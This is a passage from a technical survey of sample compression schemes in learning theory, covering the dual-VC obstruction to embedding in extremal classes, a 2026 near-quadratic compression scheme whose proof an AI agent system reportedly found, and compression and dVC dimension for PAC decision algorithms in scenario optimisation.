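In general, however, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1 but no larger, which is why the scheme has size 2^O(d). To prove the upper bound, suppose the dual class shattered a set of 2^(d+1) concepts. We could number them with strings of d + 1 bits, and for each bit position there would be a point that each concept labels with its own bit in that position. These d + 1 points would receive every possible labelling, so the VC dimension would be at least d + 1, which is a contradiction.

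A class of M = 2^(d+1) − 1 concepts attains this limit. It has one point for each subset of the concepts, and each concept gives label 1 to exactly those points whose subset includes it. The M concepts therefore receive every possible combination of labels across the points, so d* = M. But M concepts are too few to produce all 2^(d+1) labellings of d + 1 points, so the VC dimension is d. For d = 10 there are 2,047 concepts, and the vote may need a list whose length is of that order. The Halving scheme compresses the same class to ten examples, because ten halvings reduce 2,047 concepts to one. The exponential size therefore comes from the voting method rather than from the class.

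### Why a larger, tidier class does not help

Floyd and Warmuth had suggested a different route to the conjecture. A compression scheme for a class also works for every subclass, and a maximum class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size d. The conjecture would therefore follow if every class of VC dimension d were contained in a maximum class of VC dimension O(d). The result on extremal classes made this route easier, since an extremal class of VC dimension O(d) would also suffice.

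In *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings*, Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2024) proved that this plan can't succeed. For every d there is a class of VC dimension d such that every extremal class containing it has VC dimension at least 2^d − 1. Every maximum class is extremal, so the same bound holds for maximum classes containing it.

Their main step is to show that an extremal class of VC dimension k has a dual VC dimension of at most 2k + 1, exponentially below the limit for classes in general. The proof uses a topological version of Radon's theorem, the result about splitting points into two groups that also limits the number of support constraints in a convex program. Now take the class of 2^(d+1) − 1 concepts described above. Adding concepts to it can't lower the dual dimension, so an extremal class around it must satisfy

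2^(d+1) − 1 ≤ 2k + 1,

and hence k ≥ 2^d − 1. For d = 10, the smallest extremal class around the 2,047 concepts has dimension at least 1,023, although a scheme of size 10 exists without any embedding. The theorem therefore closes one route to the conjecture and gives no evidence that the conjecture is false.

Chase and colleagues mention a proof that every class of dimension d that is closed under intersection fits inside an extremal class of dimension at most 11d. For arbitrary classes, they leave open whether the dimension of the extremal class can be bounded by any function of d, even an enormous one.

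### The near-quadratic scheme of 2026

Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, proved that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) bits of side information, replacing the exponential dependence on d with a polynomial one. Like Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme, it ends in a vote among concepts, but it uses a single set of points to specify all the concepts together instead of keeping separate points for each.

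We can treat the class as finite because, by a theorem of Ben-David and Litman, a scheme size that works for every finite part of the domain also works for the whole domain. κ and ρ use the same arbitrary order on the concepts, fixed before any data arrive. κ then chooses a set W of sample points and ignores their labels. These points divide the class into cells, with two concepts in the same cell if they agree on all of W. The first concept in each cell is its *representative*, and the representatives are the voters.

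For example, the class might consist of the thresholds 1, 2, …, 10 on the line, where threshold c gives label 1 to every point up to c. If W is the points 3 and 7, the cells are the thresholds below 3, those from 3 to 6, and those from 7 upwards. With the thresholds in increasing order, the representatives are 1, 3 and 7, the first in each cell. ρ can find them from W alone because it uses the same order. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma there are at most (|W| + 1)^d cells, and the number can grow almost that fast. For d = 4, a hundred unlabelled points can specify about 4.1 million voters.

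#### Setting the weights

Suppose that W is good enough that some weighting of the representatives puts at most a quarter of the weight on the wrong label at every sample point. Then κ only has to enable ρ to find a weighting, not necessarily the same one, that puts less than half of the weight on the wrong label at each of these points, since the weighted vote is then correct on the whole sample.

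The *multiplicative weights* method does this with a few labelled examples. It starts with equal weights on the representatives. In each round, κ finds the sample point where the wrong label has the most weight, keeps that point with its correct label, and lowers by a fixed factor the weight of every representative that mislabels it. A standard theorem limits how much worse these changing weights can do, on average, than the best fixed weighting. After 8d log₂(|W| + 1) rounds, with the logarithm rounded up, the difference is less than a quarter. Because κ picked the worst point each time, the average of the weights over all rounds puts less than half on the wrong label at every sample point.

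ρ can repeat the whole calculation from the kept labelled examples. The side information specifies their order, which of them κ used more than once, and which also belong to W. Only O(d log d) of the kept examples need their labels, and the rest of the O(d² log² d) are the points in W.

#### Choosing the unlabelled points

The hard part is finding a small W that makes the supposition true. At least one concept, c*, is perfectly accurate on the sample, but it may come very late in the fixed order, behind concepts that mislabel much of the sample. W has to separate accurate concepts from the inaccurate ones ahead of them.

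κ starts with an empty W and a probability distribution that puts all its mass on c*. In each round it moves mass towards the front of the order, without moving any from one cell to another. It also raises the probability of error that it tolerates at each sample point by a small amount δ. The process can stop once the representatives carry at least a quarter of the mass, provided that the error at every point is still at most 1/16. Discarding the rest of the mass multiplies the error by at most four, which gives the required quarter.

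Mass can stop moving even in a class with only two concepts, b and c*. Suppose b comes before c* and mislabels only one sample point, x₀. In the first round, κ can move mass δ from c* to b before the limit on errors at x₀ prevents it from moving more. Since b and c* disagree at x₀, adding x₀ to W puts them in different cells, and c* becomes a representative.

In larger classes, many points together may block the mass, and there is no obvious best way to move it. Cai and colleagues choose the distribution through a game in which two players each propose a distribution within the limits. A random concept is drawn from each proposal within the same cell, and the player whose concept comes earlier in the order wins. At an equilibrium, no permitted distribution beats the chosen one more than half the time. Linear programming theory then gives a probability distribution on the blocking sample points.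 A point drawn from this distribution separates two concepts in the same cell with probability of at least order δ, provided that much mass lies between them in the order and the later one carries some mass.

There are now two cases:

- At least half of the mass lies in cells where a single concept has more than half of the cell's mass. A final batch of O((d/δ) log(1/δ)) points separates each of these dominant concepts from everything ahead of it. The dominant concepts become representatives, together carry more than a quarter of the total mass, and the process stops.
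- Otherwise, most of the mass lies in cells where it is spread over several concepts. Then some set of about 2/δ points splits these cells substantially, and the process continues.

The equilibrium matters in the second case. Cai and colleagues give an example with N sample points, all labelled 0, and N concepts that each mislabel a different point. A distribution spread evenly over these concepts is accurate, but each new point in W splits off only 1/N of the mass, so the number of points needed to split the mass in half would depend on N. The equilibrium instead puts as much mass as the error limit allows on the earliest concepts, about 1/δ of them. The number of points needed then depends only on δ.

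#### Why the process stops

An entropy argument limits the number of rounds. The entropy of the cells measures how evenly the mass is divided among them. It starts at zero, when one cell holds all the mass, and never exceeds the logarithm of the number of cells, which is at most d log₂(|W| + 1). Moving mass within cells leaves the entropy unchanged, and each continuing round then raises it by more than 1/128 of a bit.

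The entropy therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, while its upper limit grows only with the logarithm of |W|. The entropy would exceed this limit after O(d log d) rounds, so the process must stop before then. To keep the total error below 1/16 for that many rounds, δ must be of order 1/(d log d), and each continuing round adds O(d log d) points. The continuing rounds together add O(d² log² d) points, and the final batch is of the same order.

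The constants are very large. For d = 4 the proof allows up to 49,152 rounds and about 77 billion points before the final batch, while rectangles have a scheme of size 4. The theorem also doesn't provide a fast way to compute the scheme. It doesn't improve the guarantee on risk either, because a general scheme of this size needs a sample of order d²/ε, up to logarithms, while the best learners need only d/ε. The theorem matters for the relation between learning and compression because it shows that every learnable class has a compression scheme of size at most polynomial in d.

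#### How the proof was found

According to the paper's disclosure, Cogentic, a system that coordinates several AI agents, found the proof autonomously using Google's language model Gemini 4 Carbon. The prompt contained an instruction to resolve the conjecture but no hints about how to do so. It ranked three possible outcomes from best to worst: a full resolution (perhaps up to logarithmic factors), a polynomial bound, and any bound below exponential. Cogentic achieved the second, a polynomial bound.

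Its first scheme had a size of about d¹⁶. It lowered the exponent to 6 and then to 3, reached O(d² log³ d), and then removed one more logarithmic factor. The whole search cost about $344 at the model's public price. The human authors, including Moran and Warmuth, then simplified the proof, connected it to earlier work and took responsibility for its correctness.

### The remaining gap

The conjecture of size O(d) remains open. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) listed it as open in October, when the known gap was exponential, and the November proof reduced the gap to a factor of about d log² d. Almost all of the excess comes from the unlabelled points in W. No known class of two-label concepts needs more than d labelled examples. If the examples are kept without their labels, d is not always enough. Pálvölgyi and Tardos found a class of VC dimension 2 whose smallest unlabelled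 scheme has size 3.

Several attempts at a full proof have failed. Zachary Chase's *Optimally compressing VC classes* (2022) claimed a scheme of size exactly d, but Chase withdrew the paper a day later.

Other attempts start from the theory of teaching, where a *teaching set* for a concept is a set of labelled points that no other concept in the class fits. One can teach a finite class in stages, at each stage removing the concepts that are easiest to identify among those left. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the size of the largest teaching set this procedure needs, and it is at most of order d². This bound does not immediately give a compression scheme of that size, because a teacher can choose points from the whole domain, whereas κ can choose only from the sample. Mansouri and Zilles (2022) claimed to overcome this obstacle in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most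 Quadratic in the VC Dimension*. Specialists have not adopted the claim. Bourneuf and colleagues still gave 2^O(d) as the general bound in 2026, and Cai and colleagues describe their own result as the first improvement on it.

Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, construct a procedure that compresses only complete concepts, which label every point in the domain, so it would not prove the conjecture even if it worked. The procedure also relies on a false lemma, which implies that every finite class of VC dimension d contains a concept with a teaching set of size d. Mansouri and Zilles note that the recursive teaching dimension can be 5/3 times the VC dimension, which would be impossible if every such class contained such a concept.

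### Samples that no concept fits

David and colleagues observed that schemes for realisable samples are also useful in the agnostic setting, where every concept may make some errors. Suppose the best concept in the class mislabels 50 of 1000 examples. κ sets those 50 aside and compresses the other 950, which are realisable. The hypothesis that ρ builds is right on all 950, so it makes at most 50 errors on the full sample, no more than the best concept. The scheme's size does not increase, so the near-quadratic bound still applies.

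### Many labels, partial concepts and lists

The converse can fail when we change what a concept is, but bounded schemes still exist if the set of labels is fixed and finite. The *graph dimension* of such a class is the size of the largest set of points on which, for some reference labelling, its concepts produce every pattern of agreement and disagreement with that labelling. For a class of graph dimension g, Cai and colleagues construct a scheme that keeps O(g² log² g) examples.

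When the number of labels is unlimited, the graph dimension can overstate how hard a class is to compress. For example, a class on n points might have one concept for each subset A, which gives the label "A" to the points in A and "none" to all others. The class has graph dimension n, because the points where a concept agrees with the reference labelling "none, none, …" can form any subset. But one example is enough for compression, because any label other than "none" identifies the concept. Other learnable classes, however, have no compression scheme of bounded size.

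The counterexamples come from a question about colouring graphs. Alon, Saks and Seymour conjectured that if the edges of a graph can be divided into m complete two-sided pieces, each joining every vertex on its left side to every vertex on its right, then m + 1 colours are enough to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The conjecture is false, and *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) constructs graphs that violate it by as much as possible, up to constants in the exponent. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some graph with 2^O(n) pieces needs at least 2^(cn²) colours.

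Such a graph becomes a learning problem if each piece is a point and each vertex is a concept. The concept labels a piece 0 if the vertex is on its left side, 1 if the vertex is on its right side, and gives no label if the vertex is not in the piece. A concept that leaves some points unlabelled is called *partial*. Partial concepts also describe data with a margin, where a half-space gives no label to points too close to its boundary. The VC dimension here is at most 1. If two pieces received all four labellings, a vertex labelled 0 on both and a vertex labelled 1 on both would be joined by an edge in both pieces, but each edge belongs to only one piece.

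A small compression scheme for this class would yield a colouring with few colours. For each vertex, compress the sample of all pieces where its concept is defined, and use the kept examples and bits as its colour. Two vertices joined by an edge have opposite labels on some piece, so ρ must produce different hypotheses for them, and their colours differ. A scheme that keeps k examples and b bits has at most

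(2m + 1)^k · 2^(b+1)

possible colours. Since m is only 2^O(n) and the graph needs 2^(cn²) colours, k + b must be at least of order n. No fixed size works for all these graphs, even though the VC dimension never exceeds 1. Partial classes of VC dimension 1 are nevertheless PAC learnable, as Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran showed in 2021, so here learnability does not imply bounded compression.

The argument extends to ordinary concepts if each vertex has its own new label, which its concept takes wherever it was undefined. The number of labels is then about the number of vertices, which is 2^(Θ(n²)) in Pabbaraju's graphs, meaning that the exponent lies between two constant multiples of n². The lower bound of order n on the size therefore becomes Pabbaraju's lower bound of order √(log c), where c is now the number of labels. It holds for classes whose *Natarajan dimension*, a version of the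 VC dimension for several labels, is 1. The best known upper bound for Natarajan dimension d is c^O(d), so for d = 1 the size needed lies between order √(log c) and a power of c.

With infinitely many labels, a learnable class may have no compression scheme of bounded size. Pabbaraju had already proved this in 2024, as Cai and colleagues recount, with a class for which the size must grow almost as fast as log N. Every learnable class in this setting still has schemes whose size grows no faster than a power of log N.

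The converse can fail even with finitely many labels. In *list learning*, a predictor may output several labels for each point, and it errs only if the true label is not among them. Hanneke, Moran and Waknine showed in 2024 that some classes with three labels are learnable with lists of two labels but have no bounded compression scheme that produces such lists.

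## Does every PAC decision algorithm have a compression scheme?

A class of two-label classifiers is learnable exactly when it has a bounded compression scheme, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* points out. But Berger and Jungers construct a decision algorithm that is PAC and always satisfies its sampled constraints, yet has no compression scheme of any size. They also show that a decision algorithm can be PAC without finite VC dimension, the other standard condition that guarantees it.

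### One plus the sum

In an earlier example the possible decisions were the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and each sampled constraint excluded one of them. Let A add up the excluded numbers, counting repetitions, and return one more than the sum. If the samples exclude 4, 0, 1, 7, 1 and 2, A returns 16. The decision is always larger than every excluded number, so A is consistent.

The *range* of A is the set of classifiers that correspond to the decisions it can return. As with the smallest unexcluded number, the range has VC dimension 1, so A is PAC. Berger and Jungers also give a direct argument in an earlier version of the paper, which leads to a better sample size. The risk of a decision is above ε only if a fresh sample excludes that number with probability above ε. Fewer than 1/ε numbers are so likely to be excluded, and if all of them appear in the sample, a consistent algorithm avoids them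 all. N samples miss any one of them with probability below (1 − ε)^N, so

Pr[risk > ε] ≤ (1/ε)(1 − ε)^N.

For ε = δ = 0.01, this requires 917 samples. With N = 1000, the bound on the risk is 0.0092.

We can prove that A has no compression scheme by counting its outputs. Let k constraints exclude the numbers 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(k−1). Different subsets of these numbers have different sums, so A makes at least 2^k different decisions on samples made up of these constraints. In a scheme of size d, ρ receives a sequence of at most d of the k constraints, and there are at most (k + 1)^d such sequences. For d = 2 and k = 10, that means at least 1,024 decisions but at most 121 sequences. For any fixed d, 2^k exceeds (k + 1)^d once k is large enough, so A has no compression scheme of finite size, even with a fixed amount of side information.

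Here, for every N, there are samples from which κ can discard nothing. Samples of N different constraints from the list lead to C(k, N) different decisions, a number that grows like k^N. If κ always dropped at least one constraint, ρ could return only about k^(N−1) decisions, which is too few. For the samples that κ cannot shorten, the compression bound is 1, even though the true risk is almost certainly below 0.01.

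### The same problem with a different algorithm

The algorithm that returns one plus the *largest* excluded number solves the same problem, and it has a compression map of size 1. Compressibility is therefore a property of the algorithm and not of the problem, as a comparison of three consistent algorithms shows:

| Decision | Result for 4, 0, 1, 7, 1, 2 | Compression map | Compression scheme | Stable |
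|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest unexcluded number | 3 | None | Size 1 | Yes |
| One plus the largest excluded number | 8 | Size 1 | Size 1 | No |
| One plus the sum | 16 | None | None | No |

The bound of 0.0092 holds for all three, because its proof uses only consistency.

Berger and Jungers expect most PAC scenario programs to lack a compression scheme if their objective depends on the samples, so the sum may be a less contrived choice than it looks. In such programs, every sample influences the result, even if its constraint is far from the solution.

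Using an average can also rule out a compression scheme. Suppose a user takes the smallest rectangle that is centred on the mean of the 1000 points in the running example and contains them all. Every point affects the mean. If the points come from the list (1, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0), and so on, any two samples of N different points have different means, so the counting argument rules out a scheme of any size. Yet the new rectangle always contains the smallest rectangle around the points, so its risk is no higher, and the 2008 bound of 0.010 applies to it as well. A guarantee for an algorithm that has a scheme can therefore sometimes be extended to an algorithm that has none.

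### Why the theorem about classes does not apply

The range of the sum algorithm has VC dimension 1, and every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme, whose size Cai and colleagues have now reduced to nearly quadratic in the dimension. There is no contradiction, because a scheme for a class may return any hypothesis that labels the sample correctly. For example, if the samples exclude 4, 0, 1, 7, 1 and 2, a scheme for the class may return the hypothesis corresponding to 3, 5, 6 or any number from 8 upwards, but a scheme for the sum algorithm has to return 16.

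In decision problems the weaker requirement is almost trivial to meet. Every sampled constraint has the label "satisfied", so the hypothesis that *all* constraints are satisfied fits every sample, and ρ can return it even if no constraints are kept. But no number corresponds to this hypothesis, since every number is excluded by some constraint. The hypothesis does no harm if the aim is only to predict labels, but it is useless for choosing a decision.

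The theorem about classes also leaves the choice of learner open, whereas here the algorithm is fixed. The closer analogue for decisions is whether every problem with a consistent PAC algorithm has at least one such algorithm with a compression scheme. The sum algorithm is not a counterexample, because the algorithm that uses the maximum works for the same problem and has a compression scheme.

### A convex program with infinite VC dimension

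Compression can also guarantee generalisation where VC theory cannot. Berger and Jungers give a two-variable convex program whose range has infinite VC dimension. Its decision is a point in the unit disc, chosen as far to the right as the sampled constraints allow.

Some constraints are floors, which require the point to be at or above a height y between 0 and 1. With a single floor, the solution is the point at height y on the upper right quarter of the circle. By varying y, we can make the program return any point on this arc.

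The remaining constraints are convex polygons with their corners on the arc (some shrink to a line segment). To build two of them, choose a point on the arc for each subset of {1, 2}:

- the empty set: 0°
- {1}: 45°
- {2}: 60°
- {1, 2}: 67.5°

Polygon 1 is the convex hull of the top of the circle and the points whose subsets contain 1, which are at 45° and 67.5°. Polygon 2 is the convex hull of the top and the points whose subsets contain 2, which are at 60° and 67.5°. A point on the circle lies in such a polygon only if it is a corner. The point at 0° therefore satisfies neither constraint, the point at 45° satisfies only the first, the point at 60° only the second, and the point at 67.5° both. Each of the four points is the solution for a suitable floor, so the range shatters the two polygons. The same construction with 2^k points gives k polygons that the range shatters. The program contains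 such polygons for every k, so its VC dimension is infinite.

The program is nevertheless PAC. It always has a solution, because the top of the circle satisfies every constraint, and two sampled constraints are enough to determine the solution, because the program is convex with two variables. The program is also stable. For N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the curve for preferent compression bounds its risk by 0.011.

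This works because the algorithm returns only one decision. Some algorithms return the set of all decisions that satisfy the samples, and their guarantee has to cover the worst decision in the set. Berger and Jungers note that finite VC dimension is again necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. A user who may stop the solver early, or pick any feasible point, is in much the same position and can't rely on the guarantee for the optimum.

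### A necessary condition: the dVC dimension

If neither finite VC dimension nor a compression scheme is necessary, it would help to know some condition that is. Berger and Jungers propose one that looks at how the algorithm behaves on samples from a fixed set of constraints. An algorithm A *shatters* a set Z′ of constraints if, for every sample S made up of members of Z′,

A(S) satisfies the constraints in Z′ that appear in S, and violates all the others in Z′.

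The *dVC dimension* of A is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest size.

In the ordinary definition, any sample may lead to the decision that produces a given labelling. For example, the convex program shattered the polygons using floors, which are not among the polygons. In the new definition, the samples must come from Z′ itself. An algorithm that shatters Z′ in the new sense also produces every labelling of Z′, so the dVC dimension is never larger than the VC dimension of the range, but it can be much smaller.

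Both dimensions are 4 for the smallest rectangle, by the same argument about four points in a diamond and any five points. The algorithm that returns only the set of sampled points shatters every finite set, so its dVC dimension is infinite.

A compression map also bounds the dVC dimension. Suppose a consistent algorithm has a compression map κ of size d and shatters d + 1 constraints. Given all of them, it returns a decision that satisfies them all. It returns the same decision when given only the d or fewer constraints that κ keeps. But by the definition of shattering, this decision must violate every constraint that κ drops, which is a contradiction. The dVC dimension is therefore at most d. For the convex program it is at most 2, although the VC dimension is infinite.

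#### Every PAC algorithm has a finite dVC dimension

Suppose A has infinite dVC dimension. For any sample size N, choose a set Z′ of at least 2N constraints that A shatters, and let P be uniform on Z′. A sample of size N contains at most N different constraints, which is at most half of Z′. The decision violates all the other constraints in Z′, so its risk is at least 1/2. This holds for every sample, and such a P exists for every N, so no sample size brings the risk below 1/2 for all distributions. Therefore A is not PAC.

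The decision fails here because the algorithm chooses one that violates every constraint it hasn't seen, even though the correct label of every constraint is known. In the corresponding proof for classes of infinite VC dimension, no learner could know the labels of the unseen points.

#### A finite dVC dimension is not enough

An early version of the paper conjectured that, under some further assumptions, a finite dVC dimension would also be sufficient. The published version of Berger and Jungers contains a counterexample that is both consistent and stable. The decisions are subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, and each constraint requires the subset to contain a particular number a. The algorithm follows two rules:

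- If one of the samples requires 0, return only the set of sampled numbers.
- Otherwise, return every number in the interval except 0.

The algorithm is stable because it never switches rules when the current decision satisfies a new sample, and both rules leave the decision unchanged in that case.

Its dVC dimension is at most 2. Any three different constraints include two, for numbers a and b, that don't require 0. Given the constraint for a alone, the algorithm returns everything except 0. This decision also satisfies the constraint for b, which was not in the sample, so the algorithm does not shatter the three constraints.

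The algorithm is not PAC. Suppose that, under P, each sample requires 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise a number drawn uniformly from the interval. The data include 0 with probability 1 − 2^(−N), which is practically certain for N = 1000. When they do, the algorithm returns a finite set. A new sample requires a number outside this set with probability 1/2, so the risk is 1/2, and more data make this outcome more likely.

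The dVC dimension does not capture the problem because shattering requires the algorithm to behave badly on every sample from Z′, and this algorithm does well on samples without 0. A PAC guarantee fails as long as bad samples are likely.

### Planning a path around a random barrier

Berger and Jungers apply both kinds of condition to the problem of finding a short path from a start to a target. A barrier extends from the midpoint between them at a random angle, and a fixed obstacle blocks the way round underneath. The planner takes N sampled positions of the barrier and searches for a path that avoids all of them. A planner that returns the shortest path has infinite dVC dimension and so is not PAC, whereas one that returns the shortest parabola has a compression map of size 1 and so is PAC.

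The geometry is easiest to follow if all barriers are straight and equally long, with their tips on a circle around the midpoint and the start and target outside it. The shortest path then runs in straight pieces from tip to tip. Between two neighbouring tips it cuts across the circle, so any barrier with its tip between them crosses it. If the barriers are close enough to upright, the same is true of the pieces at both ends. The shortest path therefore avoids exactly the barriers in the sample, and the algorithm shatters every finite set of them. If the angle has a density over this range, a new barrier blocks the path with probability one, however many barriers the planner has seen.

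A parabola through the start and the target has one free parameter, its height. Each barrier requires some minimum height, and the shortest parabola that clears every sampled barrier has the largest of these minimum heights. Any sampled barrier that touches this parabola determines it. For N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the bound for a convex program with one variable limits the risk to 0.0046. The parabola is longer than the taut string, but part of the extra length keeps it clear of barriers the planner hasn't seen.

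Another remedy, besides restricting the path to a parabola, is to choose the shortest path that stays at least 1% of a barrier's length away from every sampled barrier. A new barrier can then reach the path only in a gap of more than about 16 degrees between neighbouring sampled barriers, or beyond the outermost ones. At most eleven such gaps fit in a half-circle, so the angles at which a barrier would block the path form a limited number of intervals. The range therefore has finite VC dimension, and the algorithm is PAC. Without the margin, the path touches the sampled barriers. With many samples, a new barrier sticks through it by only a tiny amount, but every violation counts equally towards the risk.

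### The open question about stable algorithms

The sum algorithm is not stable, because a new sample that excludes 20 is compatible with the decision 16 but changes it to 36. Many practical methods are stable, including scenario programs solved to optimality with a fixed objective, so they may behave better than the sum algorithm. Berger and Jungers leave open whether every stable PAC algorithm has a compression scheme.

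Not every PAC decision algorithm has a compression map. The algorithm that returns the smallest unexcluded number is stable and PAC but doesn't have one. It does have a compression scheme of size 1, so it doesn't settle whether every PAC decision algorithm has a scheme. Berger and Jungers believe that a non-convex program from the engineering literature, with no limit on its number of support constraints, could be turned into another counterexample for maps.

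*Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) derives the exact distribution of the risk for a family of decision rules that need not be convex. For scenario programs, the theory requires stability and, separately, that the support constraints alone reproduce the decision. The smallest-number algorithm is stable, but its support constraints alone can lead to a different decision. When the support constraints do reproduce the decision, selecting them is already a compression map, so the theory assumes a form of compression and doesn't derive it from stability.

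Berger and Jungers (2026), in *The Internal Growth Function*, look for a better criterion than the dVC dimension by adapting the growth function of a class to decision algorithms. The growth function is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on n points. The resulting guarantees cover a strictly larger class of problems than existing guarantees do. A stable, monotone algorithm is PAC if and only if it meets the new criterion, which is based on growth rather than compression.

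A counterexample to the open question would have to differ from the sum algorithm in more than stability. Suppose a consistent, stable algorithm ignores the order of its samples, and its range has VC dimension v. Take two samples from the same k constraints, and suppose the resulting decisions satisfy the same subset V of the k. By consistency, V contains both samples. By stability, adding the rest of V to either sample leaves its decision unchanged. Both decisions are therefore the one the algorithm returns for V, which makes them equal. So the algorithm has at most one decision for each labelling of the k constraints, and by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma at most

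C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, v)

decisions in total. This is exactly the number of ways to keep at most v of the k constraints, so counting outputs can never rule out a scheme of size v. The sum algorithm gets round this limit because many of its decisions satisfy all k constraints and still differ from one another. A stable counterexample would need either a range of infinite VC dimension or a proof that uses more than the number of outputs.
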